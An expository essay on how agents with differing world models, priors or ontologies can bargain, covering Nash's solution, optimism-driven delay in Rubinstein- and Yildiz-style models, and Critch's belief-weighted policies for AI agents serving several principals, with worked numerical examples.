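# How Agents With Different Models of the World Can Reach Agreement

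## What it means to bargain from different internal models

In bargaining, parties who could each go their own way settle on a joint arrangement, such as a price, a treaty or a division of work. The standard mathematical theory, from 1950, assumes a single description of the situation that every party accepts, but real parties often lack one. An employer and a union may forecast different inflation rates and still sign a wage deal, and two governments may share a river under a treaty while their engineers dispute how much water flows in it. The question is how such parties reach a deal, and whether they would do better to agree first on what the world is like.

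An agent here is a person, organisation or program that chooses actions. Its *internal model* is whatever it uses to predict the results of those actions, including its picture of itself and of other agents. Researchers who build AI agents usually call this a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Models can represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what their owners need to predict, so two good models of the same orchard may have little in common.

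Some agents have an internal model of the world even though nobody programmed one into them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for environments that the agent observes fully and in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. If the agent's performance stays within a set limit of the best possible across a varied enough set of simple goals, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model. An outsider can estimate that model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. If the agent can achieve every goal of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal takes, the bound on the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so goals a hundred times deeper reduce the bound to a tenth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the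 agent observes only in part.

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that its model can represent, and the names it gives them. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a working draft about software that runs telecom networks, uses the word in nearly this sense and also includes the names. A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent negotiates for.

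### Four contracts

Suppose a grower and a shipper each send an agent to arrange the transport of a season's fruit. The agents are considering four draft contracts. Each agent uses its own model to calculate a score for how well its principal would do under each draft, and how well it would do if they signed nothing.

| | W | X | Y | Z | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower's agent | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
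| Shipper's agent | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party expects to get, by its own estimate, if they make no deal. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a contract needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about disagreement alone. The *acceptable set* therefore contains only the deals that every party, judging by its own model, prefers to its disagreement point. Game theorists call this the individually rational set, apart from differences in how they treat ties. Only W and Z are in the set here, because the grower expects 2 from X but 3 from walking away, and the shipper expects 1 from Y but 2 from walking away.

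A mediator could find this out by asking each agent whether it would take each contract over no deal. The grower's agent would accept W, Y and Z, and the shipper's agent would accept W, X and Z, so only W and Z are acceptable to both. Neither agent has given a reason. The grower's agent may rate X low because of a frost forecast that the shipper's agent would dispute at length, but no one else needs to know that to identify the acceptable contracts.

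The agents' answers don't settle the choice between W and Z, because the grower's agent prefers Z and the shipper's agent prefers W. Requiring a *Pareto-optimal* deal, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another, doesn't help either. All four contracts are Pareto-optimal, since every step that raises the grower's number lowers the shipper's. The agents also have to answer honestly. If the grower's agent turns down W in the hope of getting Z, while the shipper's agent turns down Z in the hope of getting W, they reach no deal.

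### Nash's way of choosing

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed picking the deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. With $u$ for a party's value and $d$ for its disagreement point, the rule is to maximise

$$(u_{\text{grower}} - d_{\text{grower}}) \times (u_{\text{shipper}} - d_{\text{shipper}})$$

over the acceptable set. W gives (4 − 3) × (5 − 2) = 3. Z gives (5 − 3) × (4 − 2) = 4. The Nash bargaining solution is Z.

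Nash argued that a reasonable rule should meet four conditions, and only maximizing the product of the parties' gains satisfies all four. Kıbrıs lists the conditions in their modern form. The chosen deal should be Pareto-optimal. If the situation looks the same from both sides, the parties should gain equally. Changing the units or zero point of either party's utility scale should not change the deal. And if some deals that the parties did not choose turn out to be unavailable, the choice should stand.

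The contracts illustrate how the proof works. Their gains, with the grower's listed first and the shipper's second, are W (1, 3), X (−1, 5), Y (3, −1) and Z (2, 2). No pair adds up to more than 4, so all four contracts fit within a larger, symmetrical set of deals in which the combined gains can reach but not exceed 4. Under symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution for that set is (2, 2). Z gives these gains and is one of the real contracts, so by the last condition it remains the solution when the set is reduced to those contracts. Where the gains at the solution are unequal, rescaling one party's numbers makes them equal, and the same argument applies.

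Nash also lets the parties agree on lotteries. A coin toss between X and Y gives average gains of 1 and 2, so both agents would accept the toss. But whichever contract came up, one of them would reject it, so they would have to bind themselves before the coin landed. Lotteries do not change the answer here, because averaging cannot raise the sum of the gains above 4.

The condition about units rules out choosing an option by adding the two parties' values. If all the shipper's numbers are multiplied by ten, the products become 30 for W and 40 for Z, so Z still wins. The sums, however, go from a tie at 9 each to 54 for W and 45 for Z.

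Nash assumes that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and anyone else who wants to compute the solution must also know both sides' payoffs. This is true even though the units of each payoff scale can be changed freely, because the solution still depends on the scale's shape. Kıbrıs describes a country negotiating the tariff it will charge on European Union goods while it joins the Union. If both sides' payoffs change in a straight line with the tariff, the Nash solution is a rate of one half on a scale from zero to one. If the candidate country is instead averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to one third, even though the possible tariffs are the same.

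A party can exploit the rule by misreporting its no-deal value. Suppose the shipper's agent reports 3.5 when the true value is 2. The products are then 1.5 for W and 1 for Z, so the rule selects W and the shipper gets 5 instead of 4.

An agent can know the other side's estimates without sharing its model. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) applies Nash's rule to experts who want the same outcomes and disagree only about which treatment will achieve them. The rule maximizes the product of the experts' expected gains, each calculated from that expert's own beliefs. The paper assumes that the experts know each other's beliefs, but none of them adopts another's.

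### Three depths of difference

The two rows of the table would differ even if the agents had identical models, because growers and shippers want different things. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, distinguishes this ordinary conflict of preferences from cases where the parties "are not reasoning over the same model of the situation". Models can differ at three depths.

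In the shallowest kind of difference, the parties recognise the same events but give them different probabilities. Economic theory mostly rules this out by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that all parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) illustrates the importance of this assumption with a small example. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks 1 is twice as likely as 2 and so expects 4/3. A buyer thinks the reverse and expects 5/3. Both are risk-neutral. At a price of 3/2, each expects to gain 1/6 and knows that the other does too. Their disagreement is the only reason to trade. Such a trade could not arise with a common prior, because the "no-trade theorem" implies that it could never then be common knowledge between risk-neutral parties (each knows it, knows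 that the other knows it, and so on without end) that both expect a strict gain.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities, when the theory of choice they rely on derives both separately for each person. Evidence often brings beliefs together, which is the usual reply, but Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite work on capital punishment in which models that differ only in plausible statistical assumptions give estimates from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, finds that several candidate models can also fit the same data when agents try to learn about one another.

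It can also be hard to tell whether two parties have different priors or have just seen different things. Lipman proves a result about finite models in which neither party rules out what the other thinks possible. For any such situation, and any finite number of layers of "she thinks that he thinks", there is a second situation in which the parties have the same beliefs as in the first through all those layers, but share a prior and have received different information. An onlooker who asked about their beliefs only up to that number of layers could not tell the two situations apart.

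A deeper difference concerns the game itself. A *perceived game* is the set of players, options and payoffs as one party sees them. Hypergame theory, a branch of game theory from the 1970s, models each party as playing its own perceived game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) writes party i's game as $G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i)$, where $N_i$ is the players it perceives, $A_i$ is the actions it thinks each of them has, and $R_i$ is the preferences it attributes to them. The survey's example is rock-paper-scissors where one player does not realise that scissors is allowed. Under the ordinary rules, paper then looks unbeatable to that player, and an opponent who understands the mistake can win every round by playing scissors.

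Something similar could happen in the fruit negotiation if the shipper's agent doesn't know about the juice plant down the road that would buy the grower's crop. The agent would then put the grower's no-deal value at 1. Since contract X is worth 2 to the grower, the agent would expect the grower to accept it and would see a refusal as irrational. Trencsenyi and colleagues stress that a choice that is rational in one party's game can seem senseless in another's. More careful estimates of frost or fuel prices would not help, because the shipper's model doesn't include the juice plant as a buyer.

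In the deepest kind of difference, the parties lack each other's concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to hold a region of space at some temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc's example concerns one agent upgrading its own ontology, but the same problem can arise when one agent tries to represent what another wants. The grower may want the fruit to arrive "before it turns", which the grower judges by colour, smell and softness. If the shipper's model contains only pallets, hours and temperatures, the shipper's agent cannot state the grower's aim or draft a contract to serve it.

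Agents can have different internal models without disagreeing about any facts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies two agents who assign the same probabilities to everything they both observe but explain it with different hidden variables. It also works out when one agent's variables are guaranteed to translate into the other's. If two agents only have different names for the same thing, a dictionary is enough. But Janz and colleagues warn that "no quantity of explanation will install" a concept for which one side has no basis.

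### Two routes to a deal

Parties with different models can take the *common-model route*, in which they first agree on one description of the situation and then derive a deal from it. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes methods of this kind, out of concern that agents with different private models may fail to reach a deal that would have suited them all. On the *separate-model route*, the parties look directly for a deal that each accepts by its own model, as the grower's and shipper's agents did by answering yes or no.

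Agents can reach agreement without taking the first route, though some writers think it is unavoidable. *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the sound premise that both agents must see a plan as beneficial by their own models. It then infers that they can find a shared model which both regard as a generalisation of their own. This does not follow, because Contract Z satisfies the premise without requiring such a model. One could combine the agents' two sets of numbers and call the result a shared model, but neither agent would use it to predict anything.

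A forum discussion, *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, contains a smaller version of the same dispute. One participant divides the task into "ontology transmission", in which an agent conveys its concepts, and "value assignment", in which it says how much each concept matters. The reply is that many organisms cooperate or live side by side without an ontology or conscious valuation. This is true, but it shows only that cooperation can happen this way and gives little evidence about whether the organisms are missing something better.

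The parties might do better with a common model, because yes-or-no answers test only the deals that somebody has thought to propose. With a common model, they can search for a fifth contract that is better than Z for both of them. But a common model can also eliminate a deal. If the owner and the buyer of Lipman's asset first agreed on even odds, both would value it at exactly 3/2 and neither would have a reason to trade.

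Even parties that keep separate models need some common ground. They must be able to tell that the deal one accepts is the deal the other offered, and they need a signal that counts as acceptance. *An Ontology to support automated negotiation* (2017) gives software agents a vocabulary for the negotiation process and its rules. It keeps this vocabulary separate from the ontologies that describe what the agents are negotiating about, so two programs could share all of it without having a common concept of ripeness, for example.

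The agents must also be able to check performance, and differences in their concepts are most likely to cause problems again here. Wentworth and Lorell's agents can explain the world differently, but they have to agree on some observables and on how to divide them up. The parties to a contract have to do the same. Both agents can verify a term like "below four degrees on the sealed logger, at the dock by six on Friday", whatever they believe about fruit. But if the term is "in good condition", they can both accept it on Monday, each by its own model, and then find on Friday that they had accepted different things.

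## Why different beliefs can delay a deal, and when they do not

The grower's and shipper's agents compared each contract with having no deal at all. In most negotiations, a refusal only leads to another round, so what a party will accept today depends on what it expects to get by waiting. If both parties expect to do well later, there may be no split that both will accept now, even though both lose something by waiting. Since at least the 1930s, economists have used this kind of optimism to explain strikes, lawsuits and other costly delays. The explanation holds only under particular conditions, and optimism that lasts longer can lead to an earlier deal.

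### Taking turns

The standard model of bargaining over time comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and proposes another. They take turns until one accepts. Both players lose by waiting. In the version that later work mostly uses, a dollar in the next round is worth d dollars now, where the *discount factor* d is a number between 0 and 1.

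To find the split, let x be the share a proposer gets. The responder can refuse and propose in the next round, getting x then, which is worth d·x now. The proposer therefore has to offer d·x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d·x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 cents of a dollar and the responder about 47. They agree in the first round because both can work out what would follow a refusal and neither would gain from it. Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed cost for every round. If player 1 has the lower cost, player 1 gets the whole dollar.

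In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the players know who will make the next offer. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz has chance pick the proposer in each round and lets the players disagree about the odds. They know each other's estimates and still disagree, so they have no common prior.

In this model a player gains an advantage only by proposing, so the probability of proposing can represent bargaining power in general, even though few real negotiators wait for chance to decide who makes an offer. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) gives the example of a mediator whose compromise may be close to one side's position or the other's. The two sides can share all their information and still disagree about which side the mediator favors.

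### Two rounds

Suppose the grower's and shipper's agents have a dollar to divide. It is worth 1 today, d tomorrow and nothing after that, and each agent is sure that it will be the one to propose tomorrow. Tomorrow's proposer can take the whole dollar, because the other side would get nothing by refusing. Each agent therefore values waiting at d and won't accept less than d today. If d is more than one half, the two demands add up to more than a dollar. At d = 0.9 each agent wants 90 cents, and both know from the start that they won't agree on the first day. They wait, the dollar loses a tenth of its value, and one of them turns out to have been wrong about who would propose.

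Legal scholars and economists have used two-period models like this since the 1970s to explain why people go to court. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), a review of the field, gives the condition for a trial between parties who are neutral about risk. No settlement satisfies both sides if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than their combined legal costs divided by the award. With an award of $100,000 and legal costs of $10,000 on each side, a gap of more than 20 percentage points rules out a settlement.

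### Many rounds

Yildiz's main result in 2003 was that this argument depends on the game being short. To see why, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two parties give to their own chances of proposing in some round, and let

$$y = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

measure their joint optimism. If the grower's agent gives itself 0.8 and the shipper's agent gives itself 0.7, y is 0.5. When their beliefs match, y is 0, and when each is certain that it will propose, y is 1.

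Let $S_t$ be the sum of what the two parties expect to get, valued at the start of round $t$, before they know who will propose. $S_t$ can be more than 1 because the parties can hold beliefs that can't both be right. Each party will accept no less than $d$ times what it expects from the next round, so together they need $d\,S_{t+1}$. If that is more than 1, they can't agree, so they wait, and $S_t = d\,S_{t+1}$.

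If it is at most 1, they agree. The proposer gives the other party just enough to accept and keeps everything else, which is $1 - d\,S_{t+1}$ more than the proposer would have got by waiting. Each party expects to collect that bonus with its own probability of proposing, and those probabilities add up to 1 + y. So

$$S_t = d\,S_{t+1} + (1+y)(1 - d\,S_{t+1}) = 1 + y - d\,y\,S_{t+1}$$

The values in the table are calculated backwards from the last round, with d = 0.9 and y = 1. Setting y = 1 means each agent is always certain it will make every remaining offer.

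| Rounds left after this one | Needed for a deal now (d × next round's S) | Result | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Deal | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | Wait | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.62 | Wait | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.46 | Wait | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.31 | Wait | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.18 | Wait | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.06 | Wait | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.96 | Deal | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.94 | Deal | 1.06 |
| 9 | 0.95 | Deal | 1.05 |

With six rounds left, the agents wait through all of them, and the dollar shrinks to 53 cents. With seven or more left, they agree at once, even though they are just as optimistic.

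With seven rounds left, both agents know that a refusal now means deadlock until the end. Each still expects to take the whole dollar in the last round, but a dollar received then is worth only 48 cents now. One dollar can cover both agents' 48 cents, with about 4 cents left over, so they can agree. One round earlier, each agent is certain that it will propose next, but it also knows that the other will still be optimistic then and will hold out for 48 cents. The proposer can therefore keep at most 52 cents, which is worth 47 cents a round earlier. The agents disagree completely about who will propose, but only about 4 cents depend on it, which isn't enough to justify waiting a round. Yildiz observes that lasting optimism is bad news for each party because the other party's optimism will last too.

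### What the theorem requires

The *immediate agreement theorem* generalises the table. It assumes that the parties' odds for later rounds do not depend on who has proposed so far, and that y is zero or more in every round up to some date. Let L be the longest possible deadlock, which is six rounds when d = 0.9. Then the parties agree in any round more than L + 1 rounds before that date. If the game has no last round and the optimism never ends, they agree immediately.

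For the proof, suppose that S in the next round is between 1 and 1/d, so the parties can agree now. By the equation, this round's S is then between 1 and 2 − d. Since 2 − d is at most 1/d, they could also have agreed one round earlier. Repeating this step shows that they could have agreed in every earlier round, back to the first.

Yildiz also proves that, with enough rounds ahead, the parties agree at once as long as y never falls by more than (1 − d)/d (about 0.11 when d = 0.9) from one round to the next. Optimism causes delay when the parties expect it to fall sharply soon. The last round of a short game is an extreme case, because nobody expects to propose after it.

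The theorem covers optimism about one's share of a later agreement, but not optimism about what one could get elsewhere. Suppose each agent is sure that an outsider will offer it 60 cents tomorrow and will offer the other agent nothing. At d = 0.9, each wants at least 54 cents today, and they won't agree however many rounds the game has. An agent doesn't need the other side's consent to take an outside offer, so the other side's stubbornness doesn't lower its expectations. On the separate-model route, this means that if the parties' estimates of their disagreement points add up to more than there is to divide, more time to bargain will not produce an acceptable deal.

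Some disagreements never cause delay, even in short games. For example, if the parties disagree about how likely the talks are to collapse after a refusal, each acts on its own estimate, as a more patient or less patient party would, and they agree in the first round. Yildiz's general explanation is that parties wait when they expect some event to settle their dispute in their favour while there is still something left to bargain over.

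### Deadlines and learning

A deadline is an event of this kind. Negotiators often settle at the last moment, such as just before a trial, and Yildiz's review derives this *deadline effect* from optimism. In the last round, any division is better than nothing, so the split depends heavily on who has more bargaining power. If the last round is k rounds away, the parties wait for it whenever their optimism about that round is greater than $(1 - d^k)/d^k$, the value lost by waiting divided by the value left. Fully optimistic parties will wait until the pie has lost almost half its value, as the agents in the table do when they have six rounds left.

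Elections can delay a deal in a similar way. Simsek and Yildiz find in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* that optimists put off a deal when they expect bargaining power to become longer-lasting. A party that expects to win an election would rather negotiate afterwards, when its advantage will last.

Delay returns, even without a deadline, when the parties learn as they bargain. A party that believes it is strong expects events to prove it and the other side to then give way. If both sides believe this about themselves, both have a reason to wait. In Yildiz's 2004 model, the parties treat the chance of proposing as an unknown constant and update their estimates after every round. Suppose both agents start as if they had watched ten rounds, but the grower's agent remembers the grower proposing in eight of them and the shipper's agent remembers it proposing in only two.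 They add each real round to their tallies. After t real rounds, their joint optimism is 6/(10 + t), regardless of who proposed in them.

With d = 0.99, the model's equations give a settlement after eleven rounds, by which time delay has shrunk the pie by about 10 per cent. Both agents know the date in advance. They can't sign that deal at the start because its terms will depend on how often each has proposed by then, and each expects the count to favour itself. When they settle, their opinions still differ by 29 percentage points, and their optimism would not become negligible, by Yildiz's definition, until round 584. They settle because their opinions now change so slowly that another round of evidence isn't worth the delay.

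Agents with firm opinions therefore agree sooner. If both started with beliefs as firm as if they had already watched ten thousand rounds, neither would hope to change the other's mind, and they would agree at once. Yildiz's review puts the possible loss from this kind of waiting at about 17 per cent of the pie. It also corrects an algebraic mistake in the 2004 proof.

Some evidence from real disputes fits the learning model. The review describes a study by Watanabe of medical malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Watanabe's fitted model predicts an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, against 7.4 in the data. It estimates that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96 per cent on average, while defendants put it at 30 per cent. The plaintiffs' actual win rate was about 50 per cent. But these beliefs are estimates from a model that assumes optimism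 and learning, so the good fit shows only that the two together could produce such delays.

Optimism doesn't seem to fully explain why parties fail to settle. Parties settle more often when the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than they do under ordinary arbitration. Farber and Bazerman compared the two forms and argued that optimism alone can't account for the difference.

### More parties, or a changing pie

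The immediate agreement theorem covers two parties. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends the model to three or more parties who must all consent. The equation for S stays the same, but y can now be as high as the number of parties minus one, and d·y sets how strongly next round's S affects this round's. If d·y is at most 1, the swings in S stay small enough for agreement to extend back to the first round, so the parties settle immediately in any sufficiently long game. If d·y is above 1, the swings grow until there is a round in which the parties cannot agree.

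Ali's smallest example has three parties, five rounds and d = 0.57, and each party is certain that it will make every offer. In the last round the proposer would take the whole dollar, so in the fourth round each party demands 57 cents and they can't agree. In the third round each party will accept about 32 cents, which leaves the proposer 35. In the second round each will accept 20 cents, which leaves the proposer 60. Each party expects to be that proposer, so in the first round each demands 34 cents. The three demands add up to slightly more than a dollar, so the parties wait one round, which reduces the dollar's value by 43 per cent.

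In longer games, rounds in which the parties can agree alternate with rounds in which they can't. Ali compares this with the "ripe moments" and stalemates of real negotiations. The loss from delay depends mainly on the time between offers. Six parties who each give themselves a 90 per cent chance of proposing lose 27 per cent of the pie when d = 0.9. Ten fully optimistic parties with d = 0.12 lose 88 per cent in a single round of delay. As offers become more frequent, the loss shrinks towards zero. Majority voting also helps, because a party that holds out for too much may be left out of the winning coalition. With a simple majority, long games can produce delay only if d·y exceeds 2.

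Two parties can also waste time if the pie may grow. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, considers a small pie that may grow permanently to size 1. Once it has grown, two parties who are each certain of proposing agree immediately, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + d), the same share as in Rubinstein's game. Before it grows, each party expects to get that share, which is more than half. Suppose d = 0.9 and the small pie has a 90 per cent chance of staying small each round. A single owner would consume the small pie if its size were above 0.474, but the two optimists won't divide it unless its size is at least 0.499.

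Ortner finds that this waste usually vanishes as offers become more frequent, because the right to propose then lasts only an instant and is worth little. The waste can persist if a party with a bargaining advantage tends to keep it.

### What the parties must already share

All these parties know one another's beliefs, but Yildiz gives an example of what happens when they don't. One agent is sure that it will make every offer. The other probably shares this belief, but it may believe that it will propose in the next round. With d = 0.9, an agent with that second belief would refuse any offer below 9 cents. If the first agent thinks it more than 91 per cent likely that the other shares its belief, it does best to demand the whole dollar, which the other will refuse if it does not share that belief.

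Parties also have a reason to hide their real beliefs. Ortner proves that a party never loses, and may gain, when it becomes more optimistic and the other side knows it. So a party that could choose its publicly known beliefs would do well to choose the most extreme ones. If the other side can't observe beliefs directly, a party may refuse reasonable offers just to look confident. Yildiz expects this behaviour to cause further delays, but leaves it out of the model to isolate the effect of the disagreement itself.

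The parties also agree on who is bargaining, what they are dividing, how the rounds work and what counts as a proposal. They differ only in their probabilities, the shallowest of the three depths of difference. The measure y can't capture a gap such as the shipper's agent not knowing about the juice plant, and the model does not apply to parties who lack each other's concepts. The theorem also depends on each side correctly predicting how stubborn the other will be. An agent that predicts this wrongly may wait for a concession that never comes.

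Even a slight lack of common knowledge about the game can delay a deal. Yildiz's review reports a result by Weinstein and Yildiz about situations in which it is almost common knowledge that the players are in Rubinstein's game. For any date and any division of the pie, there is such a situation in which rational players must wait until that date and then settle on that division. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) studies a more concrete case, in which one bargainer doesn't know how much time has passed and may reasonably reject a final offer near the deadline. This gives that bargainer power, because the other party responds by making fair offers as the deadline approaches.

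### Betting on the disagreement

Even when the parties share a description, much of the delay comes from a limit on which contracts they may sign. With six rounds left, each of the two agents values waiting for the last round at 53 cents. Both would much prefer a contract that gives the whole dollar to whoever gets to propose next round. Each is certain of being that proposer, so each values the contract at 90 cents. The game doesn't allow this contract because an offer can only divide the dollar into fixed shares.

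*Bargaining Over Risky Assets* (Yıldız, 2002) models two people who want to share the risk in their assets but disagree about what those assets will pay. They can sign any contract that shares the risk or pays out according to the events they dispute, which lets them bet on their disagreement. As long as they make offers one at a time and each offer expires right away, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, and under mild further conditions it is the only one. Yıldız concludes that earlier accounts of delay through optimism implicitly assumed that the parties couldn't bet.

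Some litigants do something similar with a "high-low" agreement. They go to trial but agree in advance on a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins. Yildiz's review cites work by Prescott, Spier and Yoon showing that such a contract can be the best choice for optimistic, risk-averse parties. It lets each side bet on the verdict it expects while limiting how much that side can lose.

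## Joint plans that judge each party's gains by its own beliefs

A high-low agreement lets each side in a lawsuit keep its own forecast of the verdict. Other contracts can do the same if their terms depend on what happens. Suppose the grower will pay up to $80 to have a load of fruit carried over a mountain pass. The trip costs the shipper $60 if the pass is open and $120 if snow closes it. The shipper thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it won't accept a fixed fee below $90, which is more than the grower will pay. The grower thinks the chance of snow closing the pass is only one in ten. If they set the fee at $65 for an open pass and $125 for a closed one, the shipper makes $5 either way. The grower bears the extra cost of snow, but because it thinks snow is unlikely, it expects to pay only $71.

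### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The same idea applies to a whole plan of action. Suppose two principals jointly own an agent, such as a robot or a company. Before it starts work, they choose its *policy*, a rule for what to do after each possible series of observations. If the principals have a common prior, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$ (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). The principals then only have to bargain over the weights.

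We can see why by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. If the principals can draw lots between policies, the points fill a shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

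This argument still works if each principal's expected utility comes from that principal's own beliefs, as Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. A Pareto-optimal policy then maximises $w_1E_1[U_1] + w_2E_2[U_2]$, where $E_1$ is an average by the first principal's beliefs and $E_2$ is one by the second's. But the weights no longer stay fixed once the agent starts to observe things. If it makes one observation $o$ before it acts, the sum splits into a term for each thing it might observe:

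$$\sum_o \Big( w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o] \Big)$$

The agent can act differently after each observation, so it does best by maximising each bracket separately. Inside each bracket, the first principal's weight is $w_1P_1(o)$ rather than $w_1$.

Critch's theorem extends this to any number of steps. After a history $h$ of observations and actions, the agent chooses the action that maximises

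$$w_1P_1(h)\,E_1[U_1 \mid h] + w_2P_2(h)\,E_2[U_2 \mid h]$$

Here $P_1(h)$ and $P_2(h)$ are the probabilities that the two principals gave to the observations in $h$, taking the agent's actions as given. So the agent judges each principal's utility by that principal's beliefs, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same, which is Harsanyi's result.

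### Sharing a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Its sensor will show the cake as red or green, and neither of them cares which. Alice is 90 per cent sure of red and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green. They start with equal weights, and each values a share of the cake in proportion to its size. If the sensor shows red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If the sensor shows green, Bob gets the whole cake. Each expects 0.9 of the cake, against 0.5 from an equal split.

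Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither person cares which year it was until they bet on it.

In the simpler version, a robot with fixed equal weights is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, so it could carry out the bet by breaking ties according to colour. Critch's own version rules this out by making half a cake worth 20 to its owner and a whole cake worth 30. A robot with fixed weights then gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and otherwise cuts it in half. The bet gives each of them an expected value of 27, which no fixed weights can achieve.

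With these numbers, the robot bets only when Alice and Bob are each more than two thirds sure. If each were only 60 per cent sure, a red signal would change the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score 18 and halving it would score 20, so the robot would halve it.

The weights shift with each further independent reading. Two reds in a row make them 81 to 1, and a red followed by a green makes them equal again. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for updating beliefs, but here it determines whose goals the robot serves, giving more weight to the person whose predictions were more accurate. Critch shows that the robot behaves like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, and in the other Bob's beliefs are true and only his utility counts.

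### The simulation and its reviewers

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid called FrozenLake, where an agent moves one square at a time. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves land on the wrong square.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, it had turned towards goal 1. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the weights had shifted roughly sixfold towards the first. In the second run, the floor was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, which shows how heavily the rule penalizes a principal for being too sure.

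The researchers also calculated what the losing principal expected to get at each step. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A principal in that position may want to leave the arrangement, and Critch and Russell note that these contracts work only if both sides still honour them after the bets are settled.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper, one reviewer called the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours the other side. Critch had already conceded part of this objection, noting that a policy that serves Alice alone is also Pareto-optimal. The principals therefore still need a way to choose the starting weights that accounts for what each could get without a deal. There were also criticisms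 of the thin experiments and of the word "learning", because the agent calculates its policy from models that it has from the start.

Two reviewers also pointed out that the method needs to know the principals' beliefs, which they may be unable or unwilling to state precisely. The cake example shows that a principal can gain by misreporting them. This contradicts a third comment, which held that principals would have no reason to misreport because the rule rewards accurate predictions. Suppose Bob reports honestly, but Alice claims to think red and green equally likely, and the starting weights stay equal. After red, the robot still gives Alice the whole cake. After green, the weights are only 0.9 to 0.5 in Bob's favour, and the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18, which is less than he would get from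 an even split. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

### At least one of them is wrong

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but their average gains add up to 30 whatever the actual chance of red is. Halving the cake would give them 20 each, so at least one of them does worse on average by betting.

Another example is a duel between two gentlemen who each value winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Each gains from fighting only if his chance of winning is above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, both want to fight, although at least one of them would be better off calling off the duel.

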